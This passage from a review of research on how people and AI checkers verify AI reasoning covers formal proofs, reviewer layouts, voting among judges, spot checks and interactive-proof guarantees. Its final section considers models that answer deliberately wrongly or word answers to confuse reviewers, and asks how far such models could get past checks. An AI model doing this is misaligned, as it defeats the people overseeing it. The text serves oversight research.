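| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. So a fallacy lowered a comment's score by about 1.3 points when people thought an AI had written it, but only about 0.5 when they thought a person had. People who saw either of the two human-led labels were worse at telling good reasoning from bad, not more lenient in general, and they finished about three minutes sooner.

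This is mildly reassuring for the review of AI arguments, since people seem to stay critical when they know an argument comes from an AI. But people who saw no label were just as critical. The greater danger may be an AI argument that a colleague has tidied up and passed on under their own name.

Participants rated the comments rather than accepting or rejecting them, so the study gives no detection rate. The comments were also short, and experts often disagree about which comments in this collection are fallacious.

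### AI checkers

AI models could check inferences before or alongside people, but they have similar trouble with omissions. The six models in *Critical or Compliant?* answered the same yes-or-no question as the crowd workers and caught 70–94% of contradictions, 50–88% of inventions and 30–68% of omissions. Even with five attempts at each item, the checker never found 58% of the omissions, though it found every contradiction on every attempt.

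The wording of the instructions made a large difference:

| Instructions to the AI checker | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Clean reasoning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 20% |
| Look for any of three defined error types | 79% | 98% | 20% |
| Check especially for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 50% |

Defining the error types helped a great deal without adding false alarms. Telling the checker to look for omissions mostly made it object more often, including to half of the clean reasoning. The crowd workers saw only the first wording, which lacked the definitions. The definitions might have helped them too, but the study didn't test this.

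Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, changed what the checker could see. Their method first links each step to the earlier statements it needs. For a step *s*, these premises are a set *P* that is enough to verify *s*, with nothing to spare. If F is 1 when a step can be verified and 0 when it can't, then

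F(*s* | *P*) = 1, and F(*s* | *P* without *p*) = 0 for every *p* in *P*

A model then checks whether each step follows from its premises alone. Finally, a program goes through the links and marks every sound step that depends on a faulty one as an *accumulation error*.

The researchers tried this on solutions to school and competition mathematics problems, and report that accuracy at identifying errors rose by 6 to 16 percentage points. One of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, was an exception and lost about 5 points on competition problems. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on wrong solutions to school problems show where the gain came from:

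| Kind of step | Accuracy when the model saw everything so far | Accuracy with premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% |
| Wrong in itself | 61% | 75% |
| Sound, but built on a wrong step | 12% | 58% |

The largest gain is in the bottom row, and it comes from the program following the links. People would benefit much less from this, because someone who has rejected a step already has reason to doubt whatever depends on it. The 14-point gain on steps that are wrong in themselves is more relevant to people, but it came with an 8-point loss on correct steps, which means more false alarms.

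The study had no human reviewers, and there are reasons to doubt that people would gain as much as the models did. With the full text, the models tended to mark steps as correct, and Mukherjee and colleagues think that irrelevant earlier steps distracted them. People may skip lines that don't matter. They also lose context when they see a step without the rest, though this matters less in arithmetic. Testing this would require giving similar groups of people the same steps with and without the rest of the solution.

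The models were also better at finding planted errors than natural ones. With the full text, GPT-4o was 75% accurate on school solutions with planted errors and 54% on those with natural errors. All of these models are well behind the current best, so the exact figures are out of date, but the gap is another reason to be careful with detection rates for planted errors.

### Steps that a computer can check

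In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument in place of human reviewers. Someone first has to write the argument in a formal language such as Lean, which makes every definition, statement and inference exact enough for a program to verify. AI has made this practical for very long arguments. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of AI agents took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof, written by around 100 mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines.

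The work exposed errors in the published proofs, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses (conditions that a theorem needs but its statement leaves out). Lean rejects a step if the stated premises are not enough to prove it, even when a missing premise might seem obvious to a human reader.

Axiom also lists 34 more serious departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different route.

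People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct at first glance. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempted proof.

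For Axiom's theorem, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 of the 43.1 million lines, which is still a lot of specialist reading. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the catalogue. The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

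The formal statement sometimes differs from the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, with Lean code for 290 of their theorems. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume so.

The written proof may also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI system can change an argument's meaning while translating it into Lean, and that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right, but someone who relies on or reuses a step from the written argument can't assume that the computer has checked it.

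Arguments about the world are harder to formalize, but trying to do so can reveal omissions. To prove in Lean that the redesign made the junction safer, someone would have to add a premise that nothing else affecting accidents had changed. A reviewer could then check that premise against the traffic figures.

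## Choosing how to lay out the argument

The same premises and steps can appear as a paragraph, a numbered list, a few lines of code or a diagram. The layout could affect which errors a reviewer catches, because each makes some comparisons easy and others hard. Experiments have had mixed results on whether more structure helps, probably in part because they used different kinds of structure.

### What the reviewer sees

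One school mathematics problem from these experiments is about a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. What is its area in square feet? A solution could take any of these forms:

- Plain step-by-step text. The reviewer reads that the width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 5 feet, that the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 10 feet, and that the area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet. All the steps are visible at once.
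- One step at a time. The reviewer sees only the calculation of the width, then presses a button for the length and again for the area.
- Pseudo-code, which looks like a simplified computer program. The reviewer reads lines such as "width = 10 × 6 / 12" and can run them in order while a panel displays the value of each variable.
- A graph. Boxes contain the values, and lines between them stand for the operations. A line from the width and a line from the length meet at the area.
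- A plan followed by a solution. The text first announces that it will find the width, find the length and multiply them, and then does so.
- Subproblems. The text asks "What is the width in feet?", answers that, and carries the answer forward to the next question.

Suppose the solution omits the conversion from inches to feet and gives an area of 60 × 120 = 7,200 square feet. In the graph, a reviewer can follow the lines back from the area and see that both inputs are in inches. The plan looks fine, because "find the width, find the length, multiply" is correct with or without the mistake.

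### Interactive layouts for school mathematics

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared plain text with interactive versions of the next three layouts. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates at two US universities. Each student judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems, all in the same layout. One solution was correct, and the other nine each had a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong operation, a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Students had no time limit to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

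| Layout | Accuracy | Faulty step correctly named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers were statistically significantly more accurate, and better at naming the faulty step, with each of the three interactive layouts than with plain text. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive layouts, and time did not differ significantly between any two layouts.

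Because nine of the ten solutions were flawed, a student who rejected them all without reading them would have scored 90%, more than any of these groups. More seriously, each student judged only one sound solution. With about 31 such judgments per layout, any false-alarm rate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The graph may have made students more willing to reject any solution, and the study included too few sound solutions to rule that out.

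The published accuracy does put limits on the detection rate, though. With *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate,

accuracy = 0.9*D* + 0.1(1 − *F*)

Since *F* must be between 0 and 1, an accuracy of 73.5% means that students with plain text caught between 71% and 82% of the errors. Students with the graph caught between 84% and 95%, so they caught more errors whatever the false-alarm rates were. The possible ranges for the other two layouts overlap with the range for plain text.

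The results for naming the faulty step are better evidence that the graph helped students check the arguments, because a student who rejects every argument still has to pick the right step out of four to seven. Students scored 19 points higher on this measure with the graph than with plain text.

The graph itself may not have produced the gain. All three interactive layouts also put the question beside the solution, summarised its key values and gave each value the same colour wherever it appeared. Students with plain text saw the question without the summary or the colours. The pseudo-code layout didn't hide its later lines, yet it did about as well as the layout that revealed one step at a time, so revealing steps gradually probably didn't cause the gain. Colour alone also seems an unlikely cause, since coloured highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment sped up review but made errors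 harder to notice. The summary is a more plausible cause because it gave students a short list of values to check each step against. A further group given plain text with the summary and the colours would have shown how much the graph added.

The paper also reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with *p* = 0.004, for accuracy, for naming the faulty step and for time. Three different measures would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The separate comparisons with plain text have their own figures, so the results for accuracy and for naming the step don't depend on the repeated number. The result for time is more doubtful. The average times for the layouts differ by at most 7 seconds, while individual times had a standard deviation of about 40 seconds, so the study doesn't establish that any layout was faster.

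An appendix breaks accuracy down by type of error. The layouts did not differ significantly for any of the nine types, though the interactive ones usually scored higher, which Zhou and colleagues take to mean that the benefit extends across types of error. But each student saw only one example of each type, which again gives about 31 judgments per layout for each type. If a layout helped a great deal with wrong calculations and not at all with missing steps, this breakdown would probably not show it, so it can't settle whether a graph makes missing steps easier to notice.

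All of these results come from undergraduates checking problems written for schoolchildren. Zhou and colleagues chose these problems to study checking rather than problem-solving. The results apply best to reviewers who could do the work themselves.

### Plans and subproblems

Lim and colleagues compared six formats without colours or diagrams, and the more structured ones seemed to make checking worse. Each of the 50 participants worked on either school mathematics, questions that combine several facts, or logic puzzles. In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, with errors planted in some versions.

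| Format | Sound reasoning flagged | Errors noticed | Right step named, among people who picked a step | Votes for "most helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Subproblems | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Plan, then solution | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| General template, then solution | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |
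| Several solutions and how far they agree | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |

(The other five participants saw no difference.)

Plain text led to only two false alarms (7.7%) and the plan to only five (19.2%), so the difference in rates could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is stronger that people could locate errors better in plain text than in a plan. The percentages in the table leave out people who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. Across all flawed versions, people named the right step 88% of the time with plain text, 73% with subproblems and 50% with a plan. The gap between 88% and 50% is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even with only 24 judgments for each format.

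But those judgments cover only six flawed texts per format, so one or two awkwardly placed errors could account for much of the gap. The plan format shows some sign of this. People also had to say what kind of error they had found, and none of the 12 who named the right step in a plan chose the researchers' label, compared with 10 of the 21 who did so in plain text. The errors in the plans seem to have looked different to readers than to the researchers.

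The comparison with subproblems is further complicated because only the subproblem and template formats had planted errors in the questions that combine several facts. Their totals therefore include a subject that the other totals leave out. If equal numbers of people worked in each subject, plain text should have had noticeably fewer flawed trials than subproblems, but it had 24 and subproblems had 26. The comparison between plain text and the plan avoids this problem because neither had planted errors in that subject.

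People noticed more than nine in ten errors in every format, but the study's design probably helped them. Someone who sees the same problem six times can notice, without checking the reasoning, that a number in one version differs from the others. Reviewers of a real AI answer usually have only one version, so the high rates are weak evidence of how often they would notice an error. The study can still be used to compare how well people located errors in each format.

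### The same content as text and as a graph

Lim's formats differed in wording and length as well as layout. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept the content the same in both of its formats. A model built a map of an argument, with premises, intermediate conclusions, support and objections, then turned the map into either a graph or text with headings and bullet points. Each box in the graph contained a short phrase, and readers could hover over it to see the full statement. They could also open and close branches.

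Each of the 204 participants answered 15 questions, once before reading the AI's argument and again afterwards. Five of the 15 arguments supported a wrong answer. Some participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues, and others completed patterns of shapes. The table shows the difference between presenting the argument as a graph and as text. The two figures marked "about" follow from the published statistical model, and neither was statistically significant.

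| Outcome | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | −14 points | about +11 points |
| Replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one | +13 points | −23 points |
| Rejected the AI's right answer | about +3 points | +19 points |
| Satisfaction, on a seven-point scale | −0.76 | +0.74 |

On verbal puzzles, the graph made people much less likely to accept wrong answers and hardly more likely to reject right ones, so they got better at telling the two apart rather than just becoming more suspicious. They took about as long as people with text.

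The gain came from the hard verbal puzzles, where acceptance of wrong answers fell by 20 points. The easy puzzles showed no benefit, but only one of them came with a wrong argument, so that result depends heavily on a single question. The gain also seemed concentrated among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, perhaps because a graph helps only readers willing to trace its lines.

The graph made people worse at visual puzzles. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its boxes describing the shapes away from the picture, so readers have to keep matching the two. They also suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding, since people spent 28 seconds per question with it and 37 with text. The figures fit the first explanation better. Too much trust in the graph should mainly have led people to accept more wrong answers, but the clearest change was that they rejected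 more right ones.

The study measured final answers, and participants didn't have to name a faulty step. Some may have rejected a wrong argument because they had already solved the puzzle.

### Links between values, and extra text

Lim's and Zhou's results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on the kind of structure. Zhou's and Wang's graphs let a reader see which earlier statements a conclusion depends on, without adding new claims to check. A plan doesn't do this, and it gives the reader more text and a second place where an error could be. A reader who blames the plan for a mistake the researchers planted in the calculation would be marked wrong, which might explain part of the low score for locating errors in plans.

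The plain text in both studies was already divided into steps, so the studies test only whether adding something to such an answer helps, not whether breaking an answer into steps does. Their scores for plain text also can't be compared directly. People correctly named the faulty step 66% of the time in Zhou's study and in 88% of all flawed versions in Lim's, where they saw six versions of the same problem.

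Research on mathematical proofs also suggests that an overview and a check of the details help in different ways. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested proofs arranged in levels, with a summary of the main ideas at the top and the details further down. Students who read these proofs were better at recognising a good summary of the proof than students who read an ordinary version. They did somewhat worse on questions about how the proof justified particular claims, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. In interviews, many students complained that the proofs "jumped around", so they had to search different parts to put the argument together. Someone checking a step against a plan also has to search different parts of the argument.

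Showing the logical links in an argument doesn't always help either. Fuller and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students understood on-screen proofs with highlighted logical connections no better than proofs in ordinary text. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) reports better results for a newer, interactive system. A mathematics instructor usually preferred descriptions of a proof written by people who had explored it interactively to those written by people who had used a baseline version. All of these proof studies measured understanding, which should help a reviewer find errors but isn't the same skill.

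The number of steps may matter as much as the layout. For *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues interviewed 16 students who knew some logic and had them read proofs in long and short versions, as trees or as text. The students rated the short proofs, which left out or merged easy steps, as easier in both layouts. The researchers warn that if a proof is too short, the reader can't see how its statements interact, but also that many trivial steps can distract from the ones that matter. In a decomposed argument, a separate step for "60 is greater than 40" would give a reviewer one more thing to approve without making any error easier to find.

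### The layouts people like

Designers often ask people which layout they prefer, which takes much less work than planting errors and counting how many of them people find. But people's preferences are an unreliable guide to how well they check.

In Lim's study, the plan received 13 votes for the most helpful format and plain text received 11, a lead too small to show that people preferred the plan. Sixteen people said plain text made incorrect steps easiest to detect, while 6 chose the plan. But 16 said the plan made them most confident about deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and 4 chose plain text. As a group, participants seem to have had a fair idea of which format exposed errors, but the plan made more of them feel confident.

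Wang's participants were less satisfied with the graph on verbal puzzles, where it helped them, and more satisfied with it on visual puzzles, where it hurt them. They also rated the graph as harder work on verbal puzzles. They may have disliked it partly because it exposed errors. One participant wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", and stopped trusting the AI after that. Reviewers should become more careful after finding an error, but finding one is unlikely to raise their satisfaction scores.

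Preference and performance agreed more closely in Zhou's study. Students who used the graph were the most satisfied and the most accurate, and those who used plain text were the least satisfied and the least accurate. But each of the four groups used and rated a different layout, so no student compared them.

In other studies, preference had little to do with performance. Most participants in Alrabbaa and colleagues' study preferred short, tree-shaped proofs, but this made no difference to how well they understood the proofs. Participants in *STL* (2023), who checked formal specifications for a system, tended to prefer text to trees or bare formulas but did about equally well with all three.

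People may judge a layout partly by how easy it is to read, which they notice immediately, but they usually don't find out which errors they missed. A team choosing a layout would therefore learn more from having reviewers check a mix of sound arguments and arguments with planted errors than from asking them which layout they prefer.

### A tool that marks suspect steps

The layouts so far leave the reviewer to decide where to look. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspect steps in chains of thought, which can run to more than a hundred steps. The tool splits the text into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It compares factual claims with web search results and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. The reviewer sees the steps in a row. Suspect steps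 are red, and red arcs connect them to later steps that rely on them. Clicking a suspect step shows the evidence about it or the premises it depends on.

One user, a mathematics student who knew little about AI, examined a calculation with 97 steps. She started at the final answer and followed the red lines back to an earlier step, where the model had tried to borrow from the thousands digit but never reduced it. Links can shorten a search when, as here, the mistake is far from the wrong answer it caused.

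Sixteen people tried the tool on two flawed chains and then gave interviews. On average, they rated its help with locating errors 6.25 out of 7. They also complained about crossing lines, and one said that enough of them made it impossible to tell which steps were connected.

Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag helps people find errors better than plain text does, but they don't describe a group that read the chains as plain text. Participants' ratings show that they thought the tool helped, but in the other studies such opinions were a poor guide to whether a layout actually helped. Both chains contained errors, and the participants' task was to find them, so the sessions can't show how often people would reject a sound chain.

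Many of ReasonDiag's red marks are false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 chains that people had labelled sentence by sentence. On average, it caught 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were faulty. GPT-5, given a simple instruction to look for errors, caught 66%, and 43% of its marks were right. Nearly half of ReasonDiag's false marks came from a few early misjudgments that spread to the steps depending on them.

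The researchers accepted more false marks to miss fewer errors, because a reviewer can dismiss a false mark but would have to search the whole text for a missed error. This is sensible if reviewers check every mark. A reviewer who trusts the marks will reject many sound steps, and one who reads only the red steps will miss the 20% of errors left unmarked.

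## Combining step judgments into a verdict, and what it costs

Reviewers' judgments of individual steps are usually combined with the weakest-link rule, which accepts a conclusion only if every step has passed. This makes sense for a chain of reasoning, where one bad step can make the conclusion false. But under this rule, a single false alarm also rejects a sound argument, and reviewers have more chances to raise one when the argument is longer.

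### How small error rates add up

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects each sound step with probability *f*, and the mistakes are independent of each other. The judge passes all *n* steps of a sound argument with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so

P(sound argument rejected) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A judge who wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps (*f* = 5%) would reject about 64% of sound 20-step arguments (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the errors are independent and one rejected step is enough to reject the argument.

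| Steps | *f* = 1% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To reject only 10% of sound 20-step arguments, the judge would need an *f* of about 0.5%. People's *f* is probably much higher. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who checked single answers against a full article wrongly rejected about 9% of the right ones. At that rate, the judge would reject 85% of sound arguments with 20 such premises.

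If one of the 20 steps is flawed and the judge catches it 70% of the time, the judge rejects the argument with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.95¹⁹, or 89%, compared with 64% for sound arguments. The judge's sensitivity (*d*′) is about 2.2 on single steps but only 0.85 on whole arguments. In 19 of every 100 flawed arguments, the judge misses the real flaw and rejects the argument only because they wrongly flag a sound step.

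The formula overstates how many sound arguments fail if false alarms cluster, for example because a few judges are very strict or a few arguments are badly worded. In the extreme case where all the false alarms fall on the same arguments, only 5% of sound arguments would fail. The rate in real reviews is presumably between 5% and 64%.

### Asking more than one judge

A majority vote among three judges on each step removes most of the isolated slips. Two or more of three independent judges wrongly reject a sound step with probability

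3*f*² − 2*f*³

which is 0.7% when *f* is 5%. Over 20 steps, the chance of rejecting a sound argument falls from 64% to 13.5%, at three times the labour. Other ways of combining judges give quite different results:

| Rule for rejecting a step | Judgments for a sound 20-step argument | Sound arguments rejected | Single flaw caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge rejects it | 20 | 64% | 70% |
| One judge rejects it and a second agrees | about 21 | 5% | 49% |
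| At least two of three judges reject it | 60 | 13.5% | 78% |
| Any of three judges rejects it | 60 | 95% | 97% |

The rule in the second row adds only one judgment on average for a sound 20-step argument, because the second judge looks only at rejected steps. But it loses almost a third of the detections. A second judge who knows that a colleague has objected may also go along with the objection, so the rule would probably reject more than 5% of sound arguments. The majority vote can be reached with fewer judgments if the third judge votes only when the first two disagree. The verdict is the same, and a sound argument needs about 42 judgments instead of 60.

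Ought's film-review experiment came close to the last row, since one very low answer was almost enough to reject a claim tree. The method rejected 58% of true claims. The same share of trees would fail if each of the 32 or so answers for a depth-2 tree independently had a 2.7% chance of being that low.

Adding judges helps only if each is right more often than not. This is one of the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the others, including that voters are equally competent and decide independently. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people who looked for errors caught 39% of omissions. If three such people voted independently, the majority would catch only 34%.

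The size of the majority also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it wins by *d* votes and each voter is right with probability *p*:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ)

With *p* at 70%, three judges who agree are right 93% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one judge alone. A review that records only "passed" in both cases loses this information, and the split votes are an obvious place to spend more time.

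### When judges make the same mistakes

All these gains depend on judges making their mistakes independently. If three councillors all fail to ask about traffic at the junction, their unanimous approval is no better evidence than one councillor's approval.

Between independence and complete overlap, the result depends on the correlation ρ between judges' mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always go wrong on the same steps. A simple model in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, lets some items be more misleading than others. If one judge is wrong with probability *e*, this model implies that a majority of three is wrong with probability

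*e* [*e* + (1 − *e*)ρ] [3 − ρ − 2*e*(1 − ρ)] / (1 + ρ)

For a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives:

| Correlation between judges' mistakes | Majority wrongly rejects a sound step | Majority wrongly rejects a sound 20-step argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 3.9% | 55% |
| 1 | 5% | 64% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between voters more than doubles the share of sound arguments rejected. In the trading study, the correlation was 0.96, and a majority of three was right 59.9% of the time. Independent voters of the same quality would have been right 64.9% of the time.

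Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation on a task much closer to step review. Nine AI models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

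*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and asking them to reason in writing first made their mistakes slightly more alike. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the correlation between errors may differ for newer models.

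People's errors seem to be less correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. If that held for step review, a majority vote of three people would wrongly reject 28% to 38% of sound 20-step arguments. But this estimate can't detect a blind spot that most people share, because the study counts the majority's answer as right. The real correlation must be higher for errors that fool nearly everyone. A council worried about such errors would gain more from adding a traffic engineer than a fourth councillor.

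### What a review costs

The labour in a step review is

number of steps × judges per step × seconds per judgment

Ought's depth-1 trees took about 7 judgments each and its depth-2 trees about 32, which is 4.5 times as many, with no clear gain in accuracy. Ought didn't report how long a judgment took. If each took one minute, a depth-2 tree would take over half an hour of people's time, though many judges working at once could finish it in a few minutes.

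The user studies discussed earlier do report times, but for whole answers, claims or solutions, not for single steps:

| Study | What people checked | Slower condition | Faster condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | One answer about an article | Full article, 46 s | AI explanation, 25 s |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Solution to a problem | No highlights, 62 s | Highlights, 47 s |
| Zhou and colleagues | School mathematics solution | Plain text, 65 s | Graph, 58 s |
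| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Summary of a basketball game | No links, 150 s | Links, 119 s |
| Si and colleagues | One factual claim | Ten passages, 150 s | AI explanation, 60 s |

In three of the five studies (those by Irons, Nguyen and Si), people in the faster condition also let more errors through.

Zhou's solutions had four to seven steps, so people spent roughly 9 to 16 seconds on each step. At that rate, one judge could check 20 steps in three to five minutes. Checking a fact against an article is slower. At 46 seconds each, 20 sourced premises would take one judge about 15 minutes, or three judges about 46 minutes in total. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on a complete medical answer, including any research. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but using three judges per step can take more total time than a full review by one specialist.

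Isolated judges also each have to learn the background, which a person reading the whole argument would learn only once. If each judgment in a review of 60 requires 20 seconds of reading about the question and its terms, that adds 20 minutes of reading to the review.

### Spot checks

A cheaper method is to check only some of the steps. If a reviewer picks 5 of 20 steps at random and catches a flaw 70% of the time when looking at it, the chance of finding a single flaw is

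5/20 × 70% = 17.5%

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the same reviewer would reject 23% of sound arguments, so the review would raise false alarms more often than it found the flaw.

Spot checks work much better when an argument has many flaws. With five flawed steps among the 20, the same five checks would find at least one of them 65% of the time. Spot checks can also reveal an unreliable system even when they miss most of its errors. If a system keeps producing arguments with one flaw each, the reviewer has a 90% chance of finding at least one flaw in the first 12 arguments. This helps a council decide whether to keep using the system, but the council may already have acted on a flawed argument by then, for example by rebuilding a junction based on the third one.

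*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an argument's structure affects how well spot checks work. Suppose an AI system lists 66 of 99 published papers as supporting a claim, to show that most of them do. If the majority is actually on the other side, at least 17 of those listings must be wrong, so one random check has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a wrong one. Eleven checks, done correctly, have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the system lists only 50 of the 99, a single wrong listing is enough to overturn the majority, and a reviewer has to check all 50 to be sure.

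An argument under the weakest-link rule is like the second case, because every step has to be right. When a system supports the same conclusion with several independent lines of evidence, the reviewer's situation is closer to the first case.

### A guarantee for a reviewer who makes mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use interactive proofs, an idea from computer science, to determine how many checks a claim has to pass before a reviewer should accept it. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover without trusting it. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

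The running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

Two bounds describe such a check. The first, *q*, is the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. If at least one of *J* requirements fails, a random draw finds it with probability at least 1/*J*, so *q* = 1 − 1/*J*. The second, *c*, is the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. Together they limit how often a false claim can pass a round:

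q̄ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The review starts with a score of 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ and rejects it if the permitted rounds run out first. Here δ is the risk the reviewer is willing to take of accepting a false claim.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however cleverly the model adapts its answers. They also prove a guarantee for true claims. If an honest model gives an adequate answer in each round with probability at least *a*, and *K* rounds are enough to reach the required score, the reviewer accepts a true claim with probability at least

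(*a*₁*c*₁)(*a*₂*c*₂) … (*a*_K *c*_K)

These guarantees need several conditions:

- The claim must be definitely true or false and stay the same throughout the review.
- The bound *q* must hold in each round for the way the reviewer chooses checks, whatever the model has said so far.
- The bound *c* must hold for every answer the model might give, including one worded to confuse the reviewer.
- An adequate answer to a correctly performed check must never fail a true claim.

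The rounds don't have to be independent.

The guarantee for true claims is another form of the weakest-link formula. If the model always answers adequately and the person performs each check correctly 95% of the time, the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims after 20 checks is only 36%. Adding checks reduces the risk of accepting a false claim but increases the risk of rejecting a true one, so a review can be too long as well as too short. In one of the paper's numerical examples, which allows at most a 10% chance of accepting a false claim and a 20% chance of rejecting a true one, any length from 2 to 11 checks meets both limits.

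In other cases, no number of checks works. Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser judges each check correctly 90% of the time. Keeping the risk of missing a single conflict to 5% takes 332 random checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then practically zero. Random checks are also inefficient because they often repeat requirements. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss a single conflict at most 1% of the time. But one mistake in those 200 checks could still lead the organiser to reject a correct schedule.

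Zhang and colleagues also describe a case where small checks work better than one large one. A model has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers), and the reviewer can either redo the multiplication or run five short randomized tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The five tests meet the limits of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection. The full recalculation exceeds only the false acceptance limit, at 6.2%. This result depends on how demanding the recalculation is for a person, which the researchers had to assume. When they halve that assumed burden, the recalculation meets both limits too.

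Nobody has measured *c* for human reviewers. An average success rate from an experiment wouldn't be enough, because the bound has to hold against a model that is trying to confuse people. The paper's simulations replace the person with a second AI model and leave out the prescribed checks and the score. On difficult science questions, the second model accepted 6% to 9% of the answers that the first model had deliberately got wrong. On a harder exam, it accepted unchanged 32% of wrong first answers and 25% of right ones. These figures are weak evidence about people, but they suggest that questioning a model does little to help a verifier who can't understand its answers.

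### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

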